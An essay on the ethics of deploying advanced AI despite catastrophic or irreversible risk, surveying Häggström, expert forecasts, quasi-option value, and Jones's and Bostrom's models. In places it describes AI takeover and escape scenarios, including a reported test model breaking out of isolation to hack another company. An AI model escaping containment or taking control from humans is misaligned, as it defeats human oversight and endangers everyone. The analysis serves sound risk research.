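# When Catastrophic or Irreversible Harm from Advanced AI May Be Tolerated: The Ethics

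## The harms in question and the decision to accept them

Developers and governments that deploy advanced AI accept some chance that it will do catastrophic harm, including harm that cannot be undone. The ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that asks when one person may expose others to danger, considers whether they may accept that chance and on what conditions. Most of its standard cases are small, such as a driver on a busy road or the owner of a factory upstream of a town. Advanced AI raises the same question with far more at stake and very little agreement about the odds.

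The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by asking the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Releasing it would give many millions of customers a useful product, but there was a chance that the system would be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all.

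Häggström names three differences between the cases. The passenger knows that the probability is 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes are vastly larger with AI, both in the good the product might do and in the eight billion lives a disaster might end. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The missing permission is a reason against release, though it is hard to see how anyone could ask eight billion people. Häggström needs more argument for the other two, because an unknown probability may be below 1% as well as above it, and larger benefits weigh against larger losses.

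### Terms

Something harms a person when it leaves them worse off, in life, health, freedom or livelihood, than they would otherwise have been. A risk of harm is a chance of that happening, and someone who exposes other people to such a chance imposes a risk on them whether or not the harm follows. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and judged it very unlikely, but still wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge of the test did not know this, and their decision has to be judged by what they knew at the time.

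Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of a society, such as mass death or the collapse of vital institutions. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo or make good without imposing a burden the people affected could not bear. Either can occur without the other. The deaths in the taxi would be irreversible, but a catastrophe only for one family. A banking collapse that wrecks a country's institutions for some years may be a catastrophe from which the country recovers. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth, is both catastrophic and irreversible. Irreversibility also matters for timing, because a decision-maker who waits can still choose later.

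Deployment means putting a system to use, whether a company releases it to the public, offers it to selected customers or runs it only on its own premises. Internal use counts as deployment because it can already hurt outsiders. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that a model OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

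The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose. They can do many unrelated tasks, most of them not foreseen at release, so it is hard to list the possible harms in advance. Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will be used in, and people tend to keep discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after deployment.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the taxi, a 1% risk to four lives makes 0.04 expected deaths per jump. A driver who made a hundred such jumps, each with a new car and new passengers, would on average kill one carload of four. The other ninety-nine carloads would each arrive five minutes early, saving a little over eight hours of driving time in total. The calculation shows why the offer is bad, but it doesn't account for who would die or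 whether they had agreed to the jump.

### Four verdicts on a risk

People arguing about AI often treat four different judgements as one: that a risk is small, that it is worth taking, that it is permissible to impose, and that a person who wrongly imposed it has an excuse.

"Small" is ambiguous because it may refer to the probability alone or to the probability and the harm together. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations writing in Arab News, notes that a 10% chance of rain may not justify carrying an umbrella, but the same chance of human extinction is a different matter.

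A risk is worth taking when the benefit outweighs it. A patient may sensibly accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that cures a fatal disease, but would be foolish to accept it to gain five minutes. The size of a risk is therefore rarely enough to decide whether to take it, since even a tiny risk is not worth taking for no benefit, and a large one may be worth taking if the alternative is worse.

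Whether a risk is permissible also depends on the other people it affects. Suppose one passenger in the taxi is dying and the hospital is across the canal. The jump may now be worth it to everyone on board. But if the driver jumps without asking them, he has made a choice that belonged to them, and he may have wronged them even if the car lands safely. Not every risk requires consent, however. Pedestrians never agreed to the ordinary traffic that endangers them, yet few people think that every careful motorist wrongs them. A theory of permissible risk has to explain both reactions.

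An excuse reduces the blame someone deserves for a wrong act without making the act any less wrong. A driver who jumps the bridge with a gun at his head has an excuse. Häggström considers several explanations of why AI companies press on despite the danger: a rival would do it anyway, their own company is the one humanity can trust, they can handle it, and the market rewards speed. He adds that an explanation for a behaviour "is not automatically an excuse for it". The same reason can be offered as a justification or as an excuse. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote, as CBS News reported, that his colleagues "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If that belief is true and the reasoning sound, it might make the company's conduct permissible. If the belief is sincere but false, it can at most reduce the blame.

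### Who decides and who bears the risk

At present the developer makes the main decision. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. Under it, the company tested each new model for dangerous abilities in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The model's overall risk level was the highest level it received in any area, and this determined what OpenAI could do with the model, including whether the company could release it. OpenAI imposed these rules on itself, and its main competitors have similar ones.

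Governments could overrule such decisions, and some have begun to regulate developers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding regulation in the United States, home to the leading companies. The administration also sees a slowdown as a threat, arguing that China would not pause. Public testing bodies have a narrower role. CBS News reported that Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States.

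Most of the people who would suffer the harm have no part in the decision to accept it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate how vulnerable various groups are to 24 kinds of AI risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with them. On nearly every risk, the typical vulnerability rating for AI users and the affected public was 4 or 5 out of 5, while the affected public's responsibility rating was mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose systems received 4 or 5 for responsibility and usually 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Economists call this moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm do not suffer all of it and so have too little reason to prevent it.

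Extinction is a partial exception, because the developers would die too. The taxi driver is also in the car, which gives him a reason to be careful that the owner of a polluting factory may lack, but it gives him no authority over his passengers. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them. She compared them to the bankers of 2008, who gambled with other people's lives more than with their own.

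### How likely the harms are

The same study by Saeri and colleagues gives the most detailed recent estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of the other members and the reasons for them. Between September and November 2025, the experts considered the risks on which they had relevant knowledge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. Assuming no further measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

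They then assumed that organisations and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, and inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, were at 11% each.

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A large economy can recover from a loss of $100 billion, grave as it is, so some of the study's catastrophes are milder than the catastrophic harm at issue here. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. They may also have had quite different policies in mind when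 they judged "pragmatic" efforts. The percentages cannot be added together, because the categories overlap and one disaster may cause another. Taken at face value, though, they imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 12% even with the safeguards.

Individual developers have estimated the risk of worse outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. He was referring to future systems and called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Neither man published a calculation with his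 estimate, and others have reported both estimates differently. Häggström cites Amodei's range as an estimate of existential risk, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25% chance of extinction. The Irish Times gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

Forecasting panels have produced much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%, and of extinction at 0.38%, against 12% and 3% for the AI experts. Those forecasts predate the AI systems now in use and are now mainly of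 historical interest. The institute's newer expert panel, questioned in May and June 2026, was not much more alarmed. It put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe of similar size at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The estimates differ partly because they concern different events. An event that kills a million people is much more likely than one that kills eight hundred million, so the Delphi panel's 12% and the institute's 0.3% could both be reasonable. Hubinger's figure is harder to reconcile with the institute's. Extinction within ten years would also be a catastrophe before 2050, so anyone who gives extinction more than a 10% chance must give such a catastrophe more than 10% too, and the institute's experts gave it 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier exercise in which 22 participants all considered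 the same event, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put its probability at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Véliz takes this spread as evidence of ignorance. Predictions, she writes, "are all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but she regards all such numbers as guesses shaped partly by the forecaster's own wishes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that these forecasts, unlike most that policymakers see, do not come from any validated model or method, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

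The objection succeeds against anyone who treats 10%, or 0.38%, as a measurement. But it supports developers less than it may seem to, because if nobody knows the odds, nobody knows that they are low. A company that releases a powerful system is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject. Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict developers. Forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about who must justify what to whom.

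The ethical question therefore remains at any probability above zero, although at some probabilities it is easy to answer. In a variation on his own example, Häggström says he would not object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of death, since he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He refuses a chance of one in a hundred for the sake of five minutes. The limit of acceptable risk lies somewhere between those two figures, but probably no single number could define it, because it seems to depend on what the risk is for and who has agreed to bear it.

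## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people can do after the harm. A driver who scrapes a parked car can pay to have it repainted. If he tries to jump the rising bridge and fails, nobody can put things right, and this makes the harm worse in three ways.

Money may help the victims' relatives, but it cannot compensate the dead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable when the available remedy is inadequate, or when outsiders can never know whether it is adequate.

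No one can correct the decision either. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes can recall the cars and limit the damage to what has already happened, but if a developer cannot withdraw an AI system, the harm may continue long after the developer admits the mistake.

Finally, irreversible harm limits how much people can learn by trial and error. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. A society can't learn this way from an accident it doesn't survive. Even when the harm is smaller, information that arrives after an irreversible decision can't improve that decision, which is a reason to look for it beforehand.

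Irreversibility alone doesn't make a harm serious. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions to prevent it. He suggests that, on the simplest reading, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier" that makes a large harm weigh more but leaves a trivial one trivial.

### What stands in the way of reversal

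Writers often call a harm irreversible without saying what would prevent its reversal. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on these concepts and found that about three quarters did not define them. Some articles used "irreversible" for changes that nothing could ever reverse, such as the extinction of a species. Others used it for changes that nature might eventually undo, but too late to matter to anyone now alive.

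With AI, the obstacle may be physical, economic or political. Death is physically irreversible, because no amount of money or effort restores the person.

Other harms are reversible in principle, but only with unacceptable losses. Suppose that hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on one general-purpose system and dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it. They could switch it off and train new people, but patients would die in the meantime. Sunstein treats this kind of irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how great the losses from reversal would be. Calling such a harm irreversible therefore means judging how much people can be expected to bear.

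People may also lose the power to choose. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove could easily restore free elections, but its subjects could not force it to. The extreme case would be an AI system that took control from humans without killing anyone, which could still be an existential catastrophe.

### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect the timing of a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. Because logging is irreversible, the authorities will still have a choice next year only if they preserve the forest this year. If they may learn in the meantime how much the forest is worth, preserving it has an additional value, called quasi-option value, that a simple comparison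 of costs and benefits leaves out.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define the term as the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn the facts before choosing again, minus the value of waiting when she won't. The difference cannot be negative, because she can ignore what she learns. It is zero if there is nothing to learn, or if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

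Waiting may not be best even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting, which may be negative. Arrow and Fisher themselves had said that an irreversible act may still be the right one. The prospect of learning also doesn't favour waiting in every economic model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect is more general than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

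### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has a new system that it could use for two periods. With probability 0.9 the system is safe and yields a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 150 whenever the developer deploys it. The numbers are invented, and the units could be money, lives or anything else one can add up.

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3, so a developer choosing between now and never should deploy. If the developer can instead wait one period for a perfect test, it loses the first period's benefit but deploys only if the system is safe. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, three times that of deploying now.

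The result depends on the loss being permanent. If a dangerous system instead did 75 of damage in each period, and the developer could switch it off after the first, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 75 = 10.5, more than the 9 from waiting. The dangerous system would still do 150 of damage if left running, but the developer could learn from the first 75 that it was dangerous and prevent the rest.

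Real tests are not perfect. Suppose the test catches a dangerous system with probability *s* and raises no false alarms. Waiting, and then deploying if the system passes, is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *s*) × 150 = 15*s* − 6.

This is greater than 3 only when *s* exceeds 0.6, because waiting forgoes one period's expected benefit of 9 and avoids a share *s* of the expected loss of 15. If the test catches half the dangerous systems, waiting avoids an expected loss of 7.5 but forgoes an expected benefit of 9, so the developer should deploy now.

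With no test, deploying in the second period would be worth −6, so the developer would do better to abandon the system and get zero. The quasi-option value of the perfect test is therefore 9 − 0 = 9, while its advantage over immediate deployment is 6. The test that catches half has a quasi-option value of 1.5, which is positive but too small to justify the delay.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people learn something from it. A pause without research, or with tests that cannot detect the danger, loses the benefits and leaves the risk unchanged. Someone who proposes a pause should be able to say what people will learn from it and which findings would lead them to deploy.

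Waiting can be justified even if the test raises many false alarms. A test that caught every dangerous system would justify the delay as long as it wrongly rejected fewer than two thirds of the safe ones. If the loss were much larger, at 15,000, deploying now would be worth −1,482, and even a very poor test would improve on that. The important question would then be whether any test is good enough to justify deployment at all, because never deploying is worth zero and waiting beats that only if the test catches more than 99.4% of dangerous systems.

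The example also assumes that the developer can learn without deploying. Fisher and Hanemann discuss the opposite case, in which only the irreversible act provides the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though they think research can often supply the information instead. AI developers learn in both ways. Laboratory tests reveal some dangers, but, as Häggström noted, people keep discovering a model's abilities for months after its release.

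A limited trial may then be a good compromise. Suppose the developer first releases the system to a tenth of its users, which reduces both the benefit and the harm to a tenth and reveals whether the system is dangerous. The trial is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4, nearly as much as the perfect test. But if even a small release could cause the whole loss of 150, the trial would be worth −5.1. Staged release is a good way to learn about harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it offers much less protection against a system that could escape control from a single computer.

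### Adopting a technology gradually

A technology like AI spreads through an economy over many years, so society faces a series of decisions about where to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this process. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors using it at that point suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

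As time passes without a disaster, people in the model become more confident that none will come. A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain in output is greater than

μ × λ × η × the loss from being unable to switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced. If η were zero, the expression would be zero, and in the model each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely the disaster.

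The best course is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to move faster as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of a disaster, which, if it is coming, is expected to arrive in 20 years. They assume that half of the affected sectors cannot switch back and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

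In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. This result holds only for large damages. Where a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

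The figures of 40 and 60 years should not be read as advice. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting sacrifices nothing at first, which is hardly true of a system that is already useful. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely, or might increase the risk. If only much more capable systems are dangerous, years of harmless experience with weaker ones would be poor evidence of safety.

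Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting where the harm falls mainly on other people. They mention AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

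### When no single deployment is the point of no return

In both models the disaster happens at a particular moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of existential catastrophe decisive. It results from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. She contrasts it with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

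She illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI application in the story threatens humanity's survival by itself.

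The story shows how such a collapse could happen, though not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from the pandemic, so the comparison supports her claim about how quickly shocks spread more than her claim that the damage could be permanent. She also allows a weaker version of accumulative catastrophe, in which the outcome is a grave and lasting setback rather than an existential one, and the case for that version is stronger.

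Either version complicates the idea of an irreversible decision, because reversible decisions can have an irreversible combined result. Suppose a hundred companies each deploy a system that they could withdraw tomorrow. Together the deployments may destroy the jobs, skills and institutions that people would need in order to go back, and withdrawing any one system would not restore them. The useful question about a single deployment is therefore how much harder it makes turning back, given what others have deployed and are likely to deploy. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do permanent damage.

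Testing each system before release would do little to prevent this, because every system might pass. In the two-period example, *s* would be close to zero however thorough the test. The relevant evidence is about society, such as whether hospitals can still work during a failure or whether voters still trust an election result. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, alongside central control of the most advanced systems to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She admits that nobody yet knows which warning signs to look for. In her account, a weakening society may also recover from several disruptions, and people could mistake those recoveries for proof of its strength.

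### Delay is irreversible too

Every choice is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein observes that someone who plays tennis instead of working can never have that afternoon back, and that a five-year delay to an oil project means five years without the oil. Delaying an AI system can cause more serious irreversible losses. If the system would help doctors cure a disease, ending a year's delay would not bring back the patients who died during it.

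A rule that simply forbids irreversible harm fails because deploying advanced AI and waiting can both cause such harm, so the rule would forbid both. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks, and the money spent on the change cannot be recovered.

But the reasoning behind quasi-option value already accounts for deaths from delay. Suppose the units in the two-period example are lives. Deploying now saves 18 people on average and kills 15, for a net three lives saved, while waiting for the perfect test saves 9 and kills nobody. The deaths during the wait are a permanent loss, and they reduce the value of waiting from 18 to 9. Waiting is still better by six lives. If the test catches only half the dangerous systems, the same deaths make deploying now the better choice. Nick Bostrom's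 model of optimal delay similarly compares the deaths that waiting allows with the risk of catastrophe.

The two losses may also differ in the options they leave open. People can end a year's delay early if the evidence is good, and the survivors can still deploy the system afterward, whereas human extinction leaves nobody to make choices. This is a reason to give an existential catastrophe more weight relative to delay than its death toll alone would justify. This reason is much weaker if the feared accident would kill many people but leave society able to stop and change course. Both sides then involve permanent losses, and the size and probability of those losses matter more than whether they are called irreversible.

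Delay can also close off options. A temporary ban might become permanent because the officials who run it come to have an interest in keeping it, or a less careful developer might use the time to get ahead. Anyone who recommends waiting has to estimate these dangers along with the others. On climate change, Sunstein thinks waiting for better evidence would lose too much, and that countries should accept the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions now.

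## Weighing catastrophe against benefits

Deploying advanced AI may kill everyone, but delaying it may let people die whom it could have saved. Consequentialists judge an act only by its consequences, so they think the choice depends only on which course has the better expected results. They can therefore accept a risk of human extinction if it is small enough and the benefits are large enough.

The acceptable risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the kind of benefit. For people who are already comfortable, greater wealth justifies only a little risk. Longer life can justify much more, at least in theory, and the case for accepting high risks rests mainly on it.

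### Wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run the AI and then switches it off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at the start and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays constant afterwards.

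To compare money with lives, he needs a dollar value for a year of life. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000.

Running the AI for one more year makes every future year 10% richer. It also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years, each of which is worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is 6%. The gain is larger, and society should keep going. But as people grow richer they put a higher price on their lives, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. They should stop when

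value of a year of life, in years of consumption = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Here g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5. Americans already value a year of life more highly than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

At a 1% annual risk, the running time depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making life better. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, or when people are 55 times richer than now. This takes 40 years, and humanity's chance of surviving them is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 67%, so under these assumptions society should accept a one-in-three risk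 of extinction.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how fast, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The AI should run for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should run for 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

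The ceiling on utility explains the difference. Someone with logarithmic utility can always gain a lot by becoming much richer. Someone whose utility cannot exceed 7 already has six sevenths of what wealth could give her, so she would be foolish to risk a good life for the rest unless the odds were excellent.

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so nobody could set a policy this way.

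The model is more useful for showing who has reason to gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years of her own consumption, so she should want the AI switched on even at a yearly risk of 2%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (SIEPR, 2024), an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, reports his view that poorer countries may tolerate more risk for this reason. He adds that entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person.

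### Longer lives

Jones then considers a different choice, between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite (a singularity). AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

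| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies at most a 7.1% risk of catastrophe. Such wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if people would otherwise grow no richer. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would close much of that gap without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

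Halving the death rate has a much larger effect because wealth can make a year only so good, but there is no similar limit to how many years people can have. In Jones's phrase, longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". The model discounts future life at 1% a year plus the death rate. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted sum of future life by a third. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer.

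The result depends on the strong assumptions that AI immediately halves the death rate everywhere and that the rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. Part of the gain also comes from a larger population, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. Someone who values longer lives but sees no benefit in a larger population should accept less risk than the table shows.

### Paying to reduce the risk

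A cut-off of 25% means that adopting AI at a lower risk is better than never adopting it. But a consequentialist should choose the best option available, so a developer who accepts a 20% risk when a modest expense would reduce it to 10% acts wrongly even by this standard.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much we should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

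The answer also depends on how much the spending can reduce the risk. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would only reduce it from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

Jones then ran ten million simulations, varying the risk, how much spending reduces it, and the dollar value of a life. In his August 2025 presentation, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective. These figures count only people now alive, and giving modest weight to future generations raises the average to 18.4%. Both averages are guesses because the inputs are guesses. Still, he considers it easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, or about a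 third of 1% of American GDP.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further than Jones and makes length of life the main benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses AI far more capable than any human, which he hopes could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only what happens to people alive today.

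He estimates that they have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

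(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a risk of 97%, humanity would almost certainly die, but people could expect to live for 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than the 40 they would have without AI. If AI increased people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or one third.

Bostrom compares building such an AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation may kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will gain many years. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

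The comparison is right on one important point, that refusing a risk can itself be dangerous. A patient who declines surgery may still die of her disease, while a person who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe. But a surgeon operates on one sick patient, who has usually agreed to it. Launching the AI would be more like operating on everyone in a city at once, including healthy children, with some chance of killing them all.

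Bostrom does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. When readers objected to the figure online, he replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy and leaves out many things that matter.

### How long to wait

The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. The longer they wait, the more of them die of other causes first. Bostrom finds that the delay with the highest life expectancy is

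*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch took place today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

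| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

A short delay is best when safety research is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the work is soon done.

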